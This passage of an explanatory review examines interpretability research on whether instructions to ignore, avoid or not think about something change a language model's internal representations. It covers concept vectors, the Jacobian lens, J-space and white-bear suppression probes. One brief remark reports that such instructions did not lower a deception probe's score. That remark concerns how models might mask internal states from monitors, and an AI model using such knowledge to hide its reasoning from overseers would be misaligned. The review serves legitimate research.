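The location of the swap also matters, because information can reach the answer indirectly. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026), a study of models that process images, blocked the answer position from attending to the question, and the models still gave answers. Tokens between the question and the answer had already copied the question's content, so the answer position could read it there. Blocking attention from the grade to the insults would therefore measure only the direct route. Swapping the emotional component at the insults, in all layers, would cover the indirect routes too.

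In *Instruction Anchor*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that information from a source can reach the answer mainly through the instruction's own tokens. They gave models an image and a text that supported different answers, followed by an instruction to use one of them. Early layers copied information from both sources to the instruction tokens, where deeper layers determined which source the model would use. In those deeper layers, the answer decoded from the instruction tokens matched the model's final answer in over 95% of cases. Cutting attention from the answer to the instruction badly damaged the models' ability to use the right source, but cutting attention from the answer to the source itself made almost no difference. When an instruction follows an angry message, the place to probe may therefore be the words "ignore any emotional language", although a probe there would also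 respond to the instruction's wording.

Interventions can mislead too. After researchers disable some attention heads, later parts of a model can partly compensate, so a small effect does not prove that the heads were unimportant. A large effect can also be misleading. Hu and colleagues give the example of zebra finches, which recover their singing after permanent damage to one brain region but stop singing properly when researchers suddenly silence it, because the sudden change disrupts other regions that depend on it.

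Researchers need to compare a swap along the emotion vector with swaps along random directions. When Martorell and Bianchi steered models along their probes, the models' ratings of their own states changed in the expected direction in 25 of 32 cases, which suggests that the models use these directions. But when they compared eight of those cases with steering at the same strength along twenty random directions, only four had a larger effect than all twenty random directions.

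### How a model represents the instruction

The methods so far track the emotion through the model. Another approach is to look for the instruction and test whether the model's activations predict that it will comply. In *Do LLMs “know” internally when they follow instructions?*, Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2024) found a direction in the activations that separates prompts whose instruction a model will follow from those whose instruction it won't, before it generates any of its answer. On new tasks, a randomly chosen prompt whose instruction the model followed scored higher along this direction than a randomly chosen one whose instruction it didn't about 74% to 88% of the time, where chance is 50%.

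The direction that Heo and colleagues found predicted compliance at close to chance on types of instruction they had left out when finding it. A direction found with instructions about length or keywords would therefore probably be of little use for predicting whether a model will ignore emotion, and researchers would have to find a new one using examples of the model following and failing to follow that instruction. Moving activations along the direction improved compliance only slightly. The direction was also more closely related to the phrasing of the prompt than to the difficulty of the task, which is a reason to test several wordings before concluding that a model can't ignore emotion.

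Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested whether an instruction's vector can replace its text. Without a written instruction, models met requirements such as "answer in lowercase" about 10% of the time by accident. Adding the matching vector raised this to about 30%. With written instructions, the rate was 60% to 90%, so the vectors reproduce only part of the text's effect.

Nobody seems to have published such a vector for ignoring emotion, but it would be easy to compute from Dokme and colleagues' problems. If it pointed strongly away from the "disgusted" vector on emotional problems but not on neutral ones, the instruction would probably be suppressing the emotion at the last token of the prompt. If it were at right angles to all the emotion vectors, the instruction would have to work some other way, such as by changing which information later layers use.

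A third possibility is that the model condenses the instruction before it reads anything else. Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026), in *Patches of Nonlinearity*, tested this in small OLMo-2 models with pairs of tasks that use the same words, such as giving an adjective's comparative or its opposite. They copied the activations at the instruction's last token, usually a full stop, into a run that contained only the adjective. This helped the model produce the right answer, so a usable summary of the instruction exists before the model sees the adjective. The researchers conclude that the summary selects which pathways the later layers use. Models without instruction training formed similar summaries but did not use them this way.

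If the instruction is in the system prompt, such a summary would be available to every token of the student's complaint. The summary might change how the model encodes the insults, or it might have no effect until the model starts the arithmetic.

Bigoulaeva and colleagues also found that copying the summary at two layers together often had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of copying it at each layer alone. So an experiment that swaps activations at one layer at a time could miss most of an instruction's effect.

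### Information that a model has but barely uses

The clearest measurements of the gap between the information a model represents and the information it uses come from the N-back task, a memory task with no emotional content. A person or model sees letters one at a time and says whether each matches the letter N places earlier. If N is 2 and the letters are r, t, b, r, the right answer for the last letter is no, because the letter two places back is t. The r three places back is a lure, and both people and models often mistake lures for matches.

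Gong (2026), in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, tested two explanations for these errors in 15 models with between 70 million and 14 billion parameters. The models might attend to the wrong letter, or they might attend to the right one while other letters interfere with the decision. When models missed a true match, the attention heads most important for the task were attending elsewhere in only 7% to 16% of cases. When models mistook a lure for a match, those heads usually were attending to the lure, since they search for a matching letter, but the information needed to reject it was still present in the model. With N = 2, a probe told matches from lures almost perfectly, while the models' own preference for "match" or "no match" ranked a match above a lure only 63% of the time. The probe also correctly identified 95% of the lures that the models had mistaken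 for matches.

Gong then tested two interventions. The first made the three most important heads concentrate their attention more sharply, and the second removed half of the information about letter identity from every earlier item except the correct one. Gong scored the results with d′, which measures how well a model separates matches from non-matches and is 0 at chance. Sharpening attention raised d′ by a median of 0.05, while removing the distracting content raised it by 0.60 and improved it in 42 of 43 combinations of model and N. In the largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, d′ on the 3-back task rose from 1.60 to 3.38. Removing a random part of the activations, equal in size, had no effect.

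A simple model of the decision explains most of this. Let S be the contribution of the correct comparison, β the bias that distractors add, σ_D² and σ_z² the variance from distractors and from other noise, and α the share of distractor content that the researcher removes. Then

d′ = (S + (1 − α)β) / √((1 − α)²σ_D² + σ_z²)

Lures make β negative. With S = 2, β = −0.5 and both variances equal to 1, d′ is about 1.1 when α = 0 and about 1.6 when α = 0.5. Removing content reduces both the bias and the noise, regardless of which heads passed them on, while sharpening a few heads affects only the small share of distraction that passes through those heads. The formula predicts that removing all the content would help more than removing half, but in the experiment it helped slightly less, and Gong's model does not explain why.

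Gong's better intervention corresponds to weakening the encoding in the toy example, and the other corresponds to adjusting attention. If emotion interferes with arithmetic as lures interfere with memory, an instruction would help most by changing how the model encodes the emotional words, which it can do only if it comes before them. Neutralisation's more dependable results are consistent with this. But Gong removed the content by hand, knowing which letter was correct, and did not test whether an instruction could make a model do the same. The comparison is also limited because lures are wrong answers to the question the model is trying to answer, whereas disgust is not a possible answer to how far Elvis is from home.

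*Back to the Question* (Huynh, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing an instruction. The researchers asked models that process images a question about one picture and included up to five irrelevant pictures. In Qwen2.5-VL, five irrelevant pictures lowered accuracy by 13.1 points. Naming the relevant picture in the prompt, which amounts to telling the model to ignore the others, recovered only 2.3 of those points. The model could usually identify the right picture on its own, so finding it was not the main difficulty. When the model chose correctly and the researchers removed the other pictures, accuracy recovered completely.

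Here, however, changing attention worked well. Huynh and colleagues stopped all text tokens from attending to the irrelevant pictures in layers 9 to 17, which corrected 47% of the errors the pictures had caused and made only 5% of the correct answers wrong. The result probably differs from Gong's because this intervention covered more of the attention. Gong adjusted three heads, whereas blocking all direct attention from the text to the pictures across nine layers is nearly the same as removing the pictures. An instruction that only reduced a few heads' attention to "revolting" would leave many other routes through which that word could affect the answer.

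## Instructions to think about a concept or to ignore it

Several researchers have told a model to ignore a concept while measuring the model's internal representation of it. The concepts were mostly things like aquariums and citrus fruit, not emotions. But of the experiments described so far, these come closest to showing what "ignore the user's anger" might do to a representation.

### Thinking about aquariums while copying a sentence

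Jack Lindsey of Anthropic ran the original experiment in 2025 and describes it in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. He prompted a Claude model to write a given sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". In a second version, he told the model not to think about aquariums. Both versions called for the same sentence, so any effect of the instruction had to show up in the activations.

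Lindsey computed a concept vector for each word by prompting the model to talk about it, recording the activation just before the reply, and subtracting the average activation for other words. Lindsey then measured the cosine similarity between this vector and the activation at each token of the copied sentence.

When the prompt told Claude Opus 4.1 to think about aquariums, its activations about two thirds of the way through the layers were clearly similar to its representation of "aquariums", especially at certain tokens. When the prompt said not to think about them, the similarity was lower but still slightly above zero. The basic result held in all the Claude models that Lindsey tested, including some much weaker than Opus 4.1.

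Telling the model "If you think about aquariums, you will be rewarded" worked much like instructing it to think about them, and threatening punishment worked much like instructing it not to. The gap between the positive and negative versions was much smaller or absent when the prompt only made a statement, such as "I often think about aquariums" or "I don't often think about aquariums". So the model was responding to whether the prompt encouraged or discouraged thinking about the word, not just to a nearby "don't".

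In Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, the similarity to "aquariums" fell back to baseline by the final layer, where the model predicts the next token, but in some other models it stayed above baseline through that layer. A probe on the final layer of Opus 4.1 would therefore have found no sign of aquariums under either instruction. Dokme and colleagues measured emotional text only at the final layer, which might be the wrong place to look for the effect of an instruction.

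Lindsey suggests that a fairly simple mechanism could explain the gap. A model could estimate how much attention a token or sentence deserves and store that estimate as a tag in the keys. Attention heads would then favour tokens with higher tags. An instruction to think about something, or a promised reward, would raise the tag, and a prohibition or a threat would lower it.

If models do this, an instruction placed before the student's complaint could lower the tags on the insults. Later tokens would then attend less to the insults, although a probe might still detect the anger there at full strength. Nobody has yet located such a tag in a model's attention heads.

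### The same experiment in open models

Two replications in 2026 used models with public weights. The larger covered 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Tulu 3 families, with 0.3 billion to 235 billion parameters. In every model, the instruction to think about a word raised its representation above the level of unrelated words. The instruction not to think about it left the representation near that level, though often slightly higher. The gap generally appeared in the second half of the layers. The representation returned to baseline by the final layer most clearly in the two largest Qwen models.

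The gap showed no clear trend with model size, and models with fewer than a billion parameters had it too. If this kind of control depended on metacognition, meaning a model's monitoring of its own processing, we might expect larger models to be better at it. The researchers therefore doubt that metacognition is involved and consider attention tagging more likely. Their evidence is indirect, because they tested only a few models in each family and did not examine the attention heads. They also found that instructions did not lower the score of a probe for deception.

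The other replication used only Gemma 3 27B, but it added a condition in which the prompt never mentioned the word. Compared with this condition, telling the model not to think about the word barely strengthened the word's representation. The increase was at most a tenth of that produced by telling the model to think about the word.

Even the effect of "think about", measured by cosine similarity, was small compared with the ordinary variation between words. Two other ways of reading the same model's activations showed a much sharper contrast between the instructions. One was a sparse autoencoder, which breaks an activation down into learned features. The features for a word were active when the model was told to think about it and almost never active when it was told not to.

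The second tool, a natural language autoencoder, turns an activation into a written description. GPT-4.1 rated how clearly each description referred to the word, from 0 to 100. These are the averages for eight words and sixteen sentences:

| Prompt | Average score of all tokens | Average score of the highest token in each sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Think about the word | 54.4 | 91.4 |
| Don't think about the word | 1.2 | 10.3 |
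| No mention of the word | 0.04 | 0.2 |

When the model was told not to think about the word, the word was absent from most tokens but occasionally appeared at a single one. An experimenter who checked only one or two positions could easily miss it. The contrast between the tools also means that a small change along an emotion vector could reflect a large change in the model.

When told to think about the word, Gemma changed the sentence it was supposed to copy in 712 of 2,500 trials, usually by adding the word. When told not to think about the word, it changed the sentence only four times, always because the sentence contained that word. For example, when told not to think about bread, it changed "Fresh bread was baking in the oven" to "Warm material was progressing within the heated compartment."

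This is a small version of the problem with the loan applicant who mentions a lost job. The instruction named something the task also required, and the model left it out.

The word's representation was strongest at tokens where the word could have come next, such as the second "the" in "They watched the sunset from the rooftop", where "blood" could have followed instead of "rooftop". What these experiments count as thinking about a word may therefore partly be readiness to say it. Another method measures that readiness directly.

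### The Jacobian lens

Researchers can use a concept vector to detect only a concept they chose in advance. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, which produces a ranked list of words from any activation.

A language model multiplies its final activation by a fixed matrix, the unembedding W_U, to score every token in its vocabulary. Researchers can apply the same matrix to activations from an earlier layer, a method called the logit lens. But earlier layers store information in different directions from the last one, so the highest-scoring tokens are often meaningless.

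The Jacobian lens translates the activation first. Suppose we nudge the activation at layer ℓ and token t, and record how the final activation moves at that token and at each later token t′. For small nudges, a matrix of derivatives called the Jacobian describes the movement. Gurnee and colleagues averaged this matrix over many positions in a thousand texts:

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_ℓ(t)], with t′ ≥ t

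They then apply it to the activation they want to read:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

Here norm is the model's usual rescaling step, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities.

To see what the translation does, suppose an activation has only two numbers, and the unembedding uses the first as the score for "wall" and the second as the score for "orange". A middle layer stores the idea of citrus in the first number, so h = (2, 0). The logit lens would score "wall" 2 and "orange" 0. If later layers usually move this information to the second number, then J swaps the two numbers, giving Jh = (0, 2), and "orange" correctly scores 2.

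Averaging over unrelated texts matters because a Jacobian from one prompt would mostly reflect what the model is about to output in that prompt. The average identifies words that an activation tends to make the model more likely to produce, immediately or later, even if the model never produces them in a particular case.

In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appeared in the lens at middle layers, although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction, the answer changed from 8 to 6. *J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article, shows a similar readout for the small open model Gemma 3 4B. The Jacobian lens ranked "spiders" first at layers 22 to 24, while "spider" appeared in the logit lens only after layer 26.

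The lens has one direction for each token in the vocabulary. The *J-space* is the set of activations that can be made by adding a small number of these directions, usually no more than 25, with positive weights. The J-space part of an activation is the closest such sum to it, and accounts for at most about 10% of the variance in the model's activations. Its contents are coherent only in layers from about 38% to 92% of the model's depth.

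For concept vectors built much like Lindsey's, a median of 6% to 7% of the variance lies in the J-space, but this part has most of the effect on what a model reports. Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and then name it. Swapping the J-space part of the concept's representation for that of a second concept brought the second concept into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the remaining part, scaled to the same size, did so in 5%.

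The difference was smaller for problems with an unstated step, like the one about the spider. Swapping the J-space part of the representation redirected the answer in 61% of trials, and swapping the rest did so in 28%. That 28% fell to 6% when the researchers prevented the swap from changing the relevant part of the J-space further on.

Most of an emotion vector's length may well lie outside the J-space too. If so, an instruction could remove anger from the part that feeds the model's reasoning while barely changing the overall reading on an anger probe.

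### Irrelevant or forbidden

Gurnee and colleagues used the lens to repeat the copying experiment. They told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while writing "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall." In the middle of the word "crookedly", the lens listed "orange" at the top across a range of layers, along with words for the mental act, such as "imagine" and "thinking". In the last layers, it instead showed "edly", the next piece of the word. When the side task was to work out 3² − 2, the lens showed "nine" and then, at later layers, "seven".

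They then tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 systematically, using several wordings of each kind of instruction. For concepts and arithmetic, they counted how often the target reached the top of the list at any layer and any token of the copied sentence:

| Kind of prompt | Typical wording | How often the target reached the top |
|---|---|---|
| No mention | None | Almost never |
| Ignore | "X is irrelevant to this task" | Sometimes, but well below a bare mention |
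| Mention | X appears without any instruction | In most trials |
| Don't think | "Whatever you do, do not think about X" | About as often as with a bare mention |
| Focus | "Concentrate on X while you write" | Slightly more often than with a bare mention |

Forbidding a thought therefore achieved almost nothing beyond what naming it had already done, which the researchers liken to the white bear effect in people. Calling the concept irrelevant worked much better in all three models. (A third task, silently counting the characters in a line, did not follow this pattern. The researchers suspect that it was too hard and that some of their wordings were unclear.)

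The student's complaint is angry whether or not the system prompt mentions anger, so the better comparison for that case is between telling the model to ignore citrus fruits and merely mentioning them. The instruction to ignore did reduce the concept's presence relative to a bare mention. It looks counterproductive compared with no mention, since the model would not have represented citrus fruits if the prompt had left them out. The analogy to the student's anger is still imperfect, because a bare mention of citrus is a single word in a prompt, while the anger runs through the text that the model has to answer.

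If the result carries over to emotion, the wording of an instruction affects how well it works. "The tone of the message is irrelevant to the grade" resembles the instruction that worked, whereas "do not think about the user's anger" resembles the one that failed. Dokme and colleagues' instruction used the word "ignore" but also called the emotional language "non-functional", so it was closer to the one that worked.

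The replication in 14 open models also tried these wordings, but measured their effects with concept vectors. They gave no more control than Lindsey's original wording. The advantage of "irrelevant" may be specific to Claude models, or it may exist only in the J-space, which makes up a small part of a typical concept vector.

In a related test, Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 not to think about each of 40 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The concept reached the top five words at some point in nearly every trial. A word beginning with "fail" also reached the top five in 93% of trials, and "damn" did in 82%. In the base model, before assistant training, the figures were 17% and 30%. Neither kind of word appeared when the instruction was to think about the concept.

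The researchers tentatively interpret this as the model detecting its own failure to suppress the thought. They have not shown that the failure causes these words, and a prohibition might produce them whether or not the model follows it. Even if they are right, the finding is compatible with the doubts about metacognition in the open models, because a model could strengthen or weaken its representation of a concept with a simple mechanism, and assistant training could add some monitoring of the result.

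Another experiment suggests that a model has to represent a concept to avoid it. A sentence about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower implied France without naming it. The researchers asked Claude to name either the country described or a country that the sentence was *not* describing. Removing the direction for "France" from the earlier layers of the J-space's band hardly affected how well the model named France when asked for the country described. But it made the model about five times as likely to say "France" when asked for a different country. Removing another country's direction had a much smaller effect.

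An instruction to ignore anger may depend on the anger in the same way, but avoiding a word is only roughly similar to keeping an emotion from influencing an answer.

### What the instruction leaves unchanged

In the copying experiments, the instruction introduced a concept unrelated to the copied sentence. Another experiment by Gurnee and colleagues is more relevant to emotional text, because it measured whether an instruction changes how a model represents a property of the text itself.

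In one test, the researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 JavaScript code with the instruction "Imagine that the following code is written in Python." If the instruction changed how the model encoded the code, its activations on the code should have become more like those on real Python. In the other tests, they asked the model to imagine that a present-tense sentence was in the past tense, that a noun was a verb, and that a lowercase word was in capitals. Each of the four categories had 24 texts.

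They took two measurements at the tokens of the text. The first was how strongly the property's name, such as "python" or "past", appeared in the J-space. The second was a probe for the property itself. To build it, they subtracted the average activation for texts without the property from the average for texts with it, and then removed the part of the result that lay in the J-space. The two measurements came apart:

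| What the model read | Property's name in the J-space | Probe outside the J-space |
|---|---|---|
| Original text with the "imagine" instruction | Typically rose by several standard deviations | Stayed within about one standard deviation of baseline |
| Text that really had the property | Rose in some categories but not in others | Rose by three to six standard deviations |

The instruction came before the text, so it could have influenced the encoding of every token, but it changed little except what the model was ready to output about the text. Conversely, a sentence actually in the past tense shifted the tense probe's reading by six standard deviations, while the word "past" still ranked low in the lens.

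This is the most direct evidence available on whether an instruction changes a model's representation of what it reads. It suggests that telling a model to "ignore the user's anger" could keep words like "angry" out of the J-space while the model still encodes the insults in almost the same way. A probe on the insults could then miss the instruction's effect entirely.

The inference has weak points. Telling a model to ignore a property that the text has might work differently from telling it to imagine one that the text lacks. A model must also track grammar and programming language to predict the next token, so instructions may change its representations of them less than its representation of tone. And a probe reading within one standard deviation of baseline doesn't rule out a small change, which could matter where emotion lowers a model's accuracy by only a few percentage points.

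### The question also decides what is ready

The model's task can keep a property's name out of the J-space even without an instruction to ignore the property. Gurnee and colleagues showed this by giving the model the same passage after two different questions. For one question, the model had to predict the next word, and doing so correctly required sensitivity to some property of the passage. For the other, it had to name that property.

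In one passage, the next word had to be an adjective. When asked for the next word, the model supplied "unacceptable", and neither "adjective" nor "adj" appeared in the lens anywhere in the passage. When the model was asked what part of speech would come next in the same passage, words for "adjective" appeared at three positions, so the difference came from the question alone.

Further examples covered British and American spelling, formality, singular and plural, and tone, which is the closest of these to emotional context. For each property, its name appeared at several positions when the model had to identify it and at few or none when the model only had to continue the text. The continuation fit the property every time, so the model was using the information in both tasks. Each of these is a single example, and the researchers give no rates for a larger set of passages.

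Answering a question about exam scores does not require the model to report the tone of the message either. The word "angry" may therefore be largely absent from the J-space before anyone tells the model to ignore anger, and an instruction that names anger could put it there. If so, it might be better to state the task in the system prompt without mentioning the emotion.

### Influence outside the J-space

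Keeping anger out of the J-space would protect an answer only if the anger affects the answer through the J-space. In some tasks, information affects the output without going through the J-space. The researchers gave the model passages in Spanish and swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for an author who wrote in the language of the passage, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage.

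They also removed the ten most active J-space directions at every token across a band of layers. The model then failed almost completely at questions that required an unstated intermediate step and became much worse at summarising and translating, but it could still classify the sentiment of a text about as well as before. Information about valence therefore remains outside the J-space in a form the model can use, at least for a simple judgement. If that information also affects a moral rating or a refund decision, an instruction that changes only the J-space would leave the bias in place.

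Arithmetic is a more promising case, because the J-space contains the intermediate results, and other material can compete with them. When Gurnee and colleagues told the model both to concentrate on citrus fruits and to solve a problem silently while copying a sentence, the answer reached the top five words in 72% of trials, down from 95% when the problem was the only side task. The concept and the answer also tended to appear at different tokens. Where one was present, the other was present 9% of the time, compared with 29% in a control that measured the two tasks in separate prompts. When the model was given two concepts and no calculation, the concepts shared tokens about as often as expected by chance.

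Emotional wording might interfere with a calculation in the same way, by bringing in words like "revolting" that compete with the numbers. This would fit the errors that Dokme and colleagues attribute to "attention competition". If so, an instruction that kept such words out of the J-space should reduce those errors.

But it might help less when the model writes out its reasoning. Removing the J-space directions hurt the model's performance on maths problems much less when it solved them step by step than when it answered immediately, presumably because it had written down the intermediate results. Dokme and colleagues tested their instruction only with step-by-step reasoning, where this benefit would be smallest.

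### Objections to the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues interpret the J-space as a *global workspace*, a term from neuroscience for a small store of information that many brain processes can use at once. Anthropic invited outside experts to comment, including two neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) are largely enthusiastic but raise several doubts.

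Dehaene and Naccache argue that information enters the brain's workspace all at once or not at all. The original draft of Gurnee and colleagues' paper had not shown this for the J-space, but they later added an experiment in which they fed the model a blend of two country names. Early layers represented the two countries in proportion to the blend, but from about 38% of the model's depth the activations mostly settled on one country or the other. If emotional content enters the J-space in the same abrupt way, an instruction might keep anger out completely in some runs and have no effect in others. Averaging over many runs would then make it look as if the instruction slightly weakened the anger every time.

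Dehaene and Naccache also thought that 25 active words was a lot for a workspace, since human working memory holds three or four items. Many of those words were aspects of a single idea. When the model read lists of unrelated words, only about six were present at a time across all layers, and one or two in any single layer. The two neuroscientists still see an important difference from the brain, which sustains a thought through loops of activity that a transformer lacks within a single pass.

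Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long, who study the possibility of consciousness in AI systems, question how well the lens captures whatever workspace a model has. The lens has one direction per token, but many tokens are fragments or punctuation, and many concepts need several tokens. For example, "blackmail" showed up only as "black". Butlin and colleagues accept that some representations are especially available for report and reasoning, but are not yet convinced that these belong to one unified system. The wide influence of the J-space directions is also less surprising than it seems, because the lens selects directions for their influence on later output.

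Incomplete coverage would affect the two main findings differently. If the lens misses part of the true workspace, the absence of "angry" from its list does not prove that the model has set the anger aside. No single token expresses a state like "resentful but trying to be polite", so the lens might never show it clearly. But incomplete coverage does little to explain the result of the experiment with the imagined Python code. If the probe outside the J-space had still contained workspace content, the instruction should have changed that probe's reading, but the reading barely changed.

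Gurnee and colleagues also acknowledge that they do not know what causes a representation to enter the J-space, although they can read what is in it. Attention tagging is one possible cause, but their experiments neither confirm it nor rule it out.

### From words to moods

Nearly all the concepts in these experiments were ordinary words, numbers or grammatical properties, so applying the results to a user's mood is an inference. A word like "aquariums" names a topic that a model can drop from a copied sentence without losing anything, but anger in a complaint is spread over many words and often isn't named. Sofroniew and colleagues derived their emotion vectors from stories that avoid the emotion word. An instruction that makes "angry" less prominent in the lens output might not affect that kind of representation.

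In nine of Gurnee and colleagues' other prompts, a user mentioned a recent death while asking for practical help, such as how to preserve a late relative's letters. Words like "sorry", "grief" and "sympathy" ranked at or near the top of the lens output while the assistant-trained model was still reading the message. In the base model, they tended to appear only after the reply had begun. A reaction to a user's loss can therefore enter the J-space early enough to affect the whole answer. The researchers did not tell the model to ignore the loss.

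A good first test of whether the findings extend to emotion would be to add "The user's feelings are irrelevant to this task" to the same nine prompts, read the lens and an emotion probe on the user's message, and compare both readings with those from a version that mentions no death. If emotion behaves like programming language and tense, the lens reading for "grief" should fall while the reading from the probe outside the J-space stays the same. If both fall, the instruction has changed how the model encodes the message.

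## What remains inside when a model avoids a forbidden subject

Developers more often tell a model not to mention a subject than not to think about it. A model can avoid mentioning a subject by changing only its words, so this instruction is a good test of how much a model's output can differ from its internal representations. Most research on this draws on the psychologist Daniel Wegner's experiments on people.

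### The white bear in people

Wegner, Schneider and colleagues (1987), in *Paradoxical Effects of Thought Suppression*, had 34 students say aloud whatever came to mind during two five-minute periods. The students tried not to think of a white bear in one period and tried to think of one in the other, and they rang a bell each time it came to mind. During suppression they still reported the bear 6.8 times on average, usually when they had finished a sentence and fallen silent. Students who suppressed the thought first reported it 22.1 times when they later tried to think of it, compared with 16.4 times for students who began by trying to think of it. Psychologists call this later increase the rebound effect.

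*Ironic processes of mental control* (Wegner, 1994) explains such results with two mental processes. One searches for other things to think about, which takes effort. The other checks for the forbidden thought, which takes little effort but keeps the thought easy to recall. If the person is tired or busy, the search weakens while the checking continues, and the thought comes back.

In a related experiment, described in *Ironic processes in the mental control of mood and mood-related thought* (1993), Wegner, Erber and Zanakos asked people who were recalling a happy or sad event to make their mood better or worse. People with nothing else to do succeeded, but those who also had to rehearse a nine-digit number reported the opposite change in mood.

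The evidence for these effects is weaker than their fame suggests. *Ironic Effects of Thought Suppression* (2020), a meta-analysis of 31 studies, found a rebound effect with or without a demanding second task. But Niczyporuk (2025), in *The effectiveness and adaptiveness of suppressing unwanted thoughts*, points out that the effect went in the opposite direction in 46% of the cases in that meta-analysis, and was no longer statistically significant after a correction for bias from small studies. While people are suppressing a thought, they usually have it less often than people who aren't trying to suppress it, unless they are also busy with something else. So even in people, a prohibition generally works to some extent at the time.

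### Probing for a forbidden concept

Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, tested whether a forbidden concept stays in a model's activations. They used 17 categories of concept, including weapons, self-harm, politics and fraud as well as white bears, and 136 writing tasks. Each task had five versions:

| Condition | Text added to "Describe an arctic environment." |
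|---|---|
| Absent | None |
| Mentioned | "Include white bear in the description." |
| Suppressed | "Do not mention white bear." |
| Indirectly suppressed | "Do not mention or allude to a large white mammal living in arctic regions." |
| Unrelated | "Do not mention flowers." |

For each concept, they trained probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B to separate sentences that involve the concept from similar sentences that don't, such as one about a polar bear near an ice shelf and one about snow on an empty ice field. They then applied the probes to the five kinds of prompt. A probe gives a score between 0 and 1, which the researchers treat as a measure of how recoverable the concept is. These are the average scores at the layer where the suppressed and absent conditions differed most:

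| Activations the probe used | Layer | Absent | Suppressed | Indirectly suppressed | Mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last token | 3 | 0.389 | 0.667 | 0.604 | 0.366 |
| Average of all tokens | 1 | 0.160 | 0.792 | 0.664 | 0.761 |
| Tokens associated with the concept | 4 | 0.073 | 0.883 | 0.556 | 0.873 |

At the last token, the prohibition raised the score by 0.278 at layer 3, but the increase shrank in deeper layers. With all tokens averaged, it raised the score by 0.632 at layer 1, and the score stayed high through almost the whole model. Ramnauth and Scassellati conclude that suppression changes what a model expresses far more than what it represents.

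### How much of this the prompt guarantees

The conclusion may be right, but the averaged scores are weak evidence for it. Like Dokme and colleagues' averages, they include activations at the words that reveal the subject, here "white bear". If two of a prompt's twelve tokens name the bear, they make up a sixth of the average whatever the model does later, so a probe for bears should respond even if the instruction works perfectly.

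At the concept's own tokens, the probe's score for the token embeddings (layer 0) was 0.802 in both the suppressed and mentioned conditions. The probe detected the word itself, and no instruction could have affected the word's embedding at that stage.

For an instruction to ignore something already in the text, the relevant comparison is between telling the model to include a concept and telling it to avoid the same concept. As in the test with citrus fruits, a prompt that leaves the concept out is the wrong baseline. At layer 12, the score was 0.903 when the model was told to include the concept, 0.830 when it was told to avoid it, and 0.140 when the prompt left it out. The prohibition therefore removed about a tenth of the increase that came with the concept's presence, and a similar share or less at the other layers reported. This small drop supports Ramnauth and Scassellati's conclusion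 better than the large increases they emphasise.

The early peak at the last token probably has a simple cause too. The suppression prompt ends with the concept's name, whereas the mention prompt ends with "in the description". In early layers, the last token mostly reflects the words just before it, which would explain why an instruction to mention a white bear scored no higher there (0.366) than a prompt without one (0.389).

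Results from deeper layers are more informative, and they suggest that the instruction does change something. At the last token of the prompt, where the model begins to work out its reply, the forbidden concept faded with depth, while a concept that the model was supposed to include remained prominent. A working instruction could produce this pattern, with the concept still encoded where the prompt names it but less present where the model chooses its words. Prohibitions looked less effective in the J-space experiments, where "do not think about X" left a concept about as prominent as a bare mention did. But those experiments checked for the concept at any token of a copied sentence, not just where a reply begins.

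Ramnauth and Scassellati used the indirect prompts to rule out an effect of the name alone. Forbidding "a large white mammal living in arctic regions" raised the averaged score by up to about 0.5 in Llama, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B. This shows that the name isn't necessary, but words like "white" and "arctic" are still strong clues to a polar bear. In Mistral, the increase was largest at layer 0, before the model has combined information from the separate words. Llama and Gemma also had large increases in their late layers, so they had probably identified the animal described, which is necessary for understanding the instruction. The study had no prompt asking the model to *include* a large white arctic mammal, which would have shown how much the prohibition added.

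### Attention to the forbidden words

The N-back experiments showed that a concept can be recoverable from activations without affecting anything. Ramnauth and Scassellati therefore measured the model's attention to the tokens associated with each concept.

The paper's text gives average attention to the concept as 0.001 under suppression and 0.012 under mention, with a difference of −0.002, but these numbers are inconsistent. The appendix gives 0.01189 for mention and −0.00194 for the difference, which puts suppression at about 0.010. The prohibition therefore reduced average attention by about a sixth, whereas a suppression figure of 0.001 would make the reduction more than nine tenths.

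A few attention heads instead attended more to the forbidden name. The ten with the largest increases were all in layers 8 to 15, led by head 4 of layer 14 with an increase of 0.068. The researchers suggest that specialised heads might handle forbidden material. The name's position could also explain the increases, because a head that favours recent words would attend more to "white bear" at the end of a prompt than in the middle.

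One experiment compared "do not mention white bear" with "do not mention flowers" to test whether any prohibition would have the same effect. Average attention to the words for the bear did not differ significantly (p = 0.55), but the comparison used only seven pairs of prompts, probably because most prompts about flowers contain no words for a bear. With so few pairs, the result neither supports nor rules out an effect specific to the forbidden concept.

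Some individual heads differed in those seven pairs, including head 4 of layer 14 (p = 0.006). Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so about six would reach that level by chance. Three of the five strongest heads also stood out in the comparison with mention, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but both comparisons used attention under the same suppression instruction.

### Traces in the replies

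The model's replies offer another way to detect a lingering concept. Ramnauth and Scassellati scored how similar in meaning each reply was to the forbidden concept, and counted how often the reply named it:

| Condition | Similarity to the concept | Replies that named it |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | 0.275 | 10.0% |
| Mentioned | 0.395 | 48.3% |
| Suppressed | 0.284 | 0% |
| Indirectly suppressed | 0.282 | 0% |
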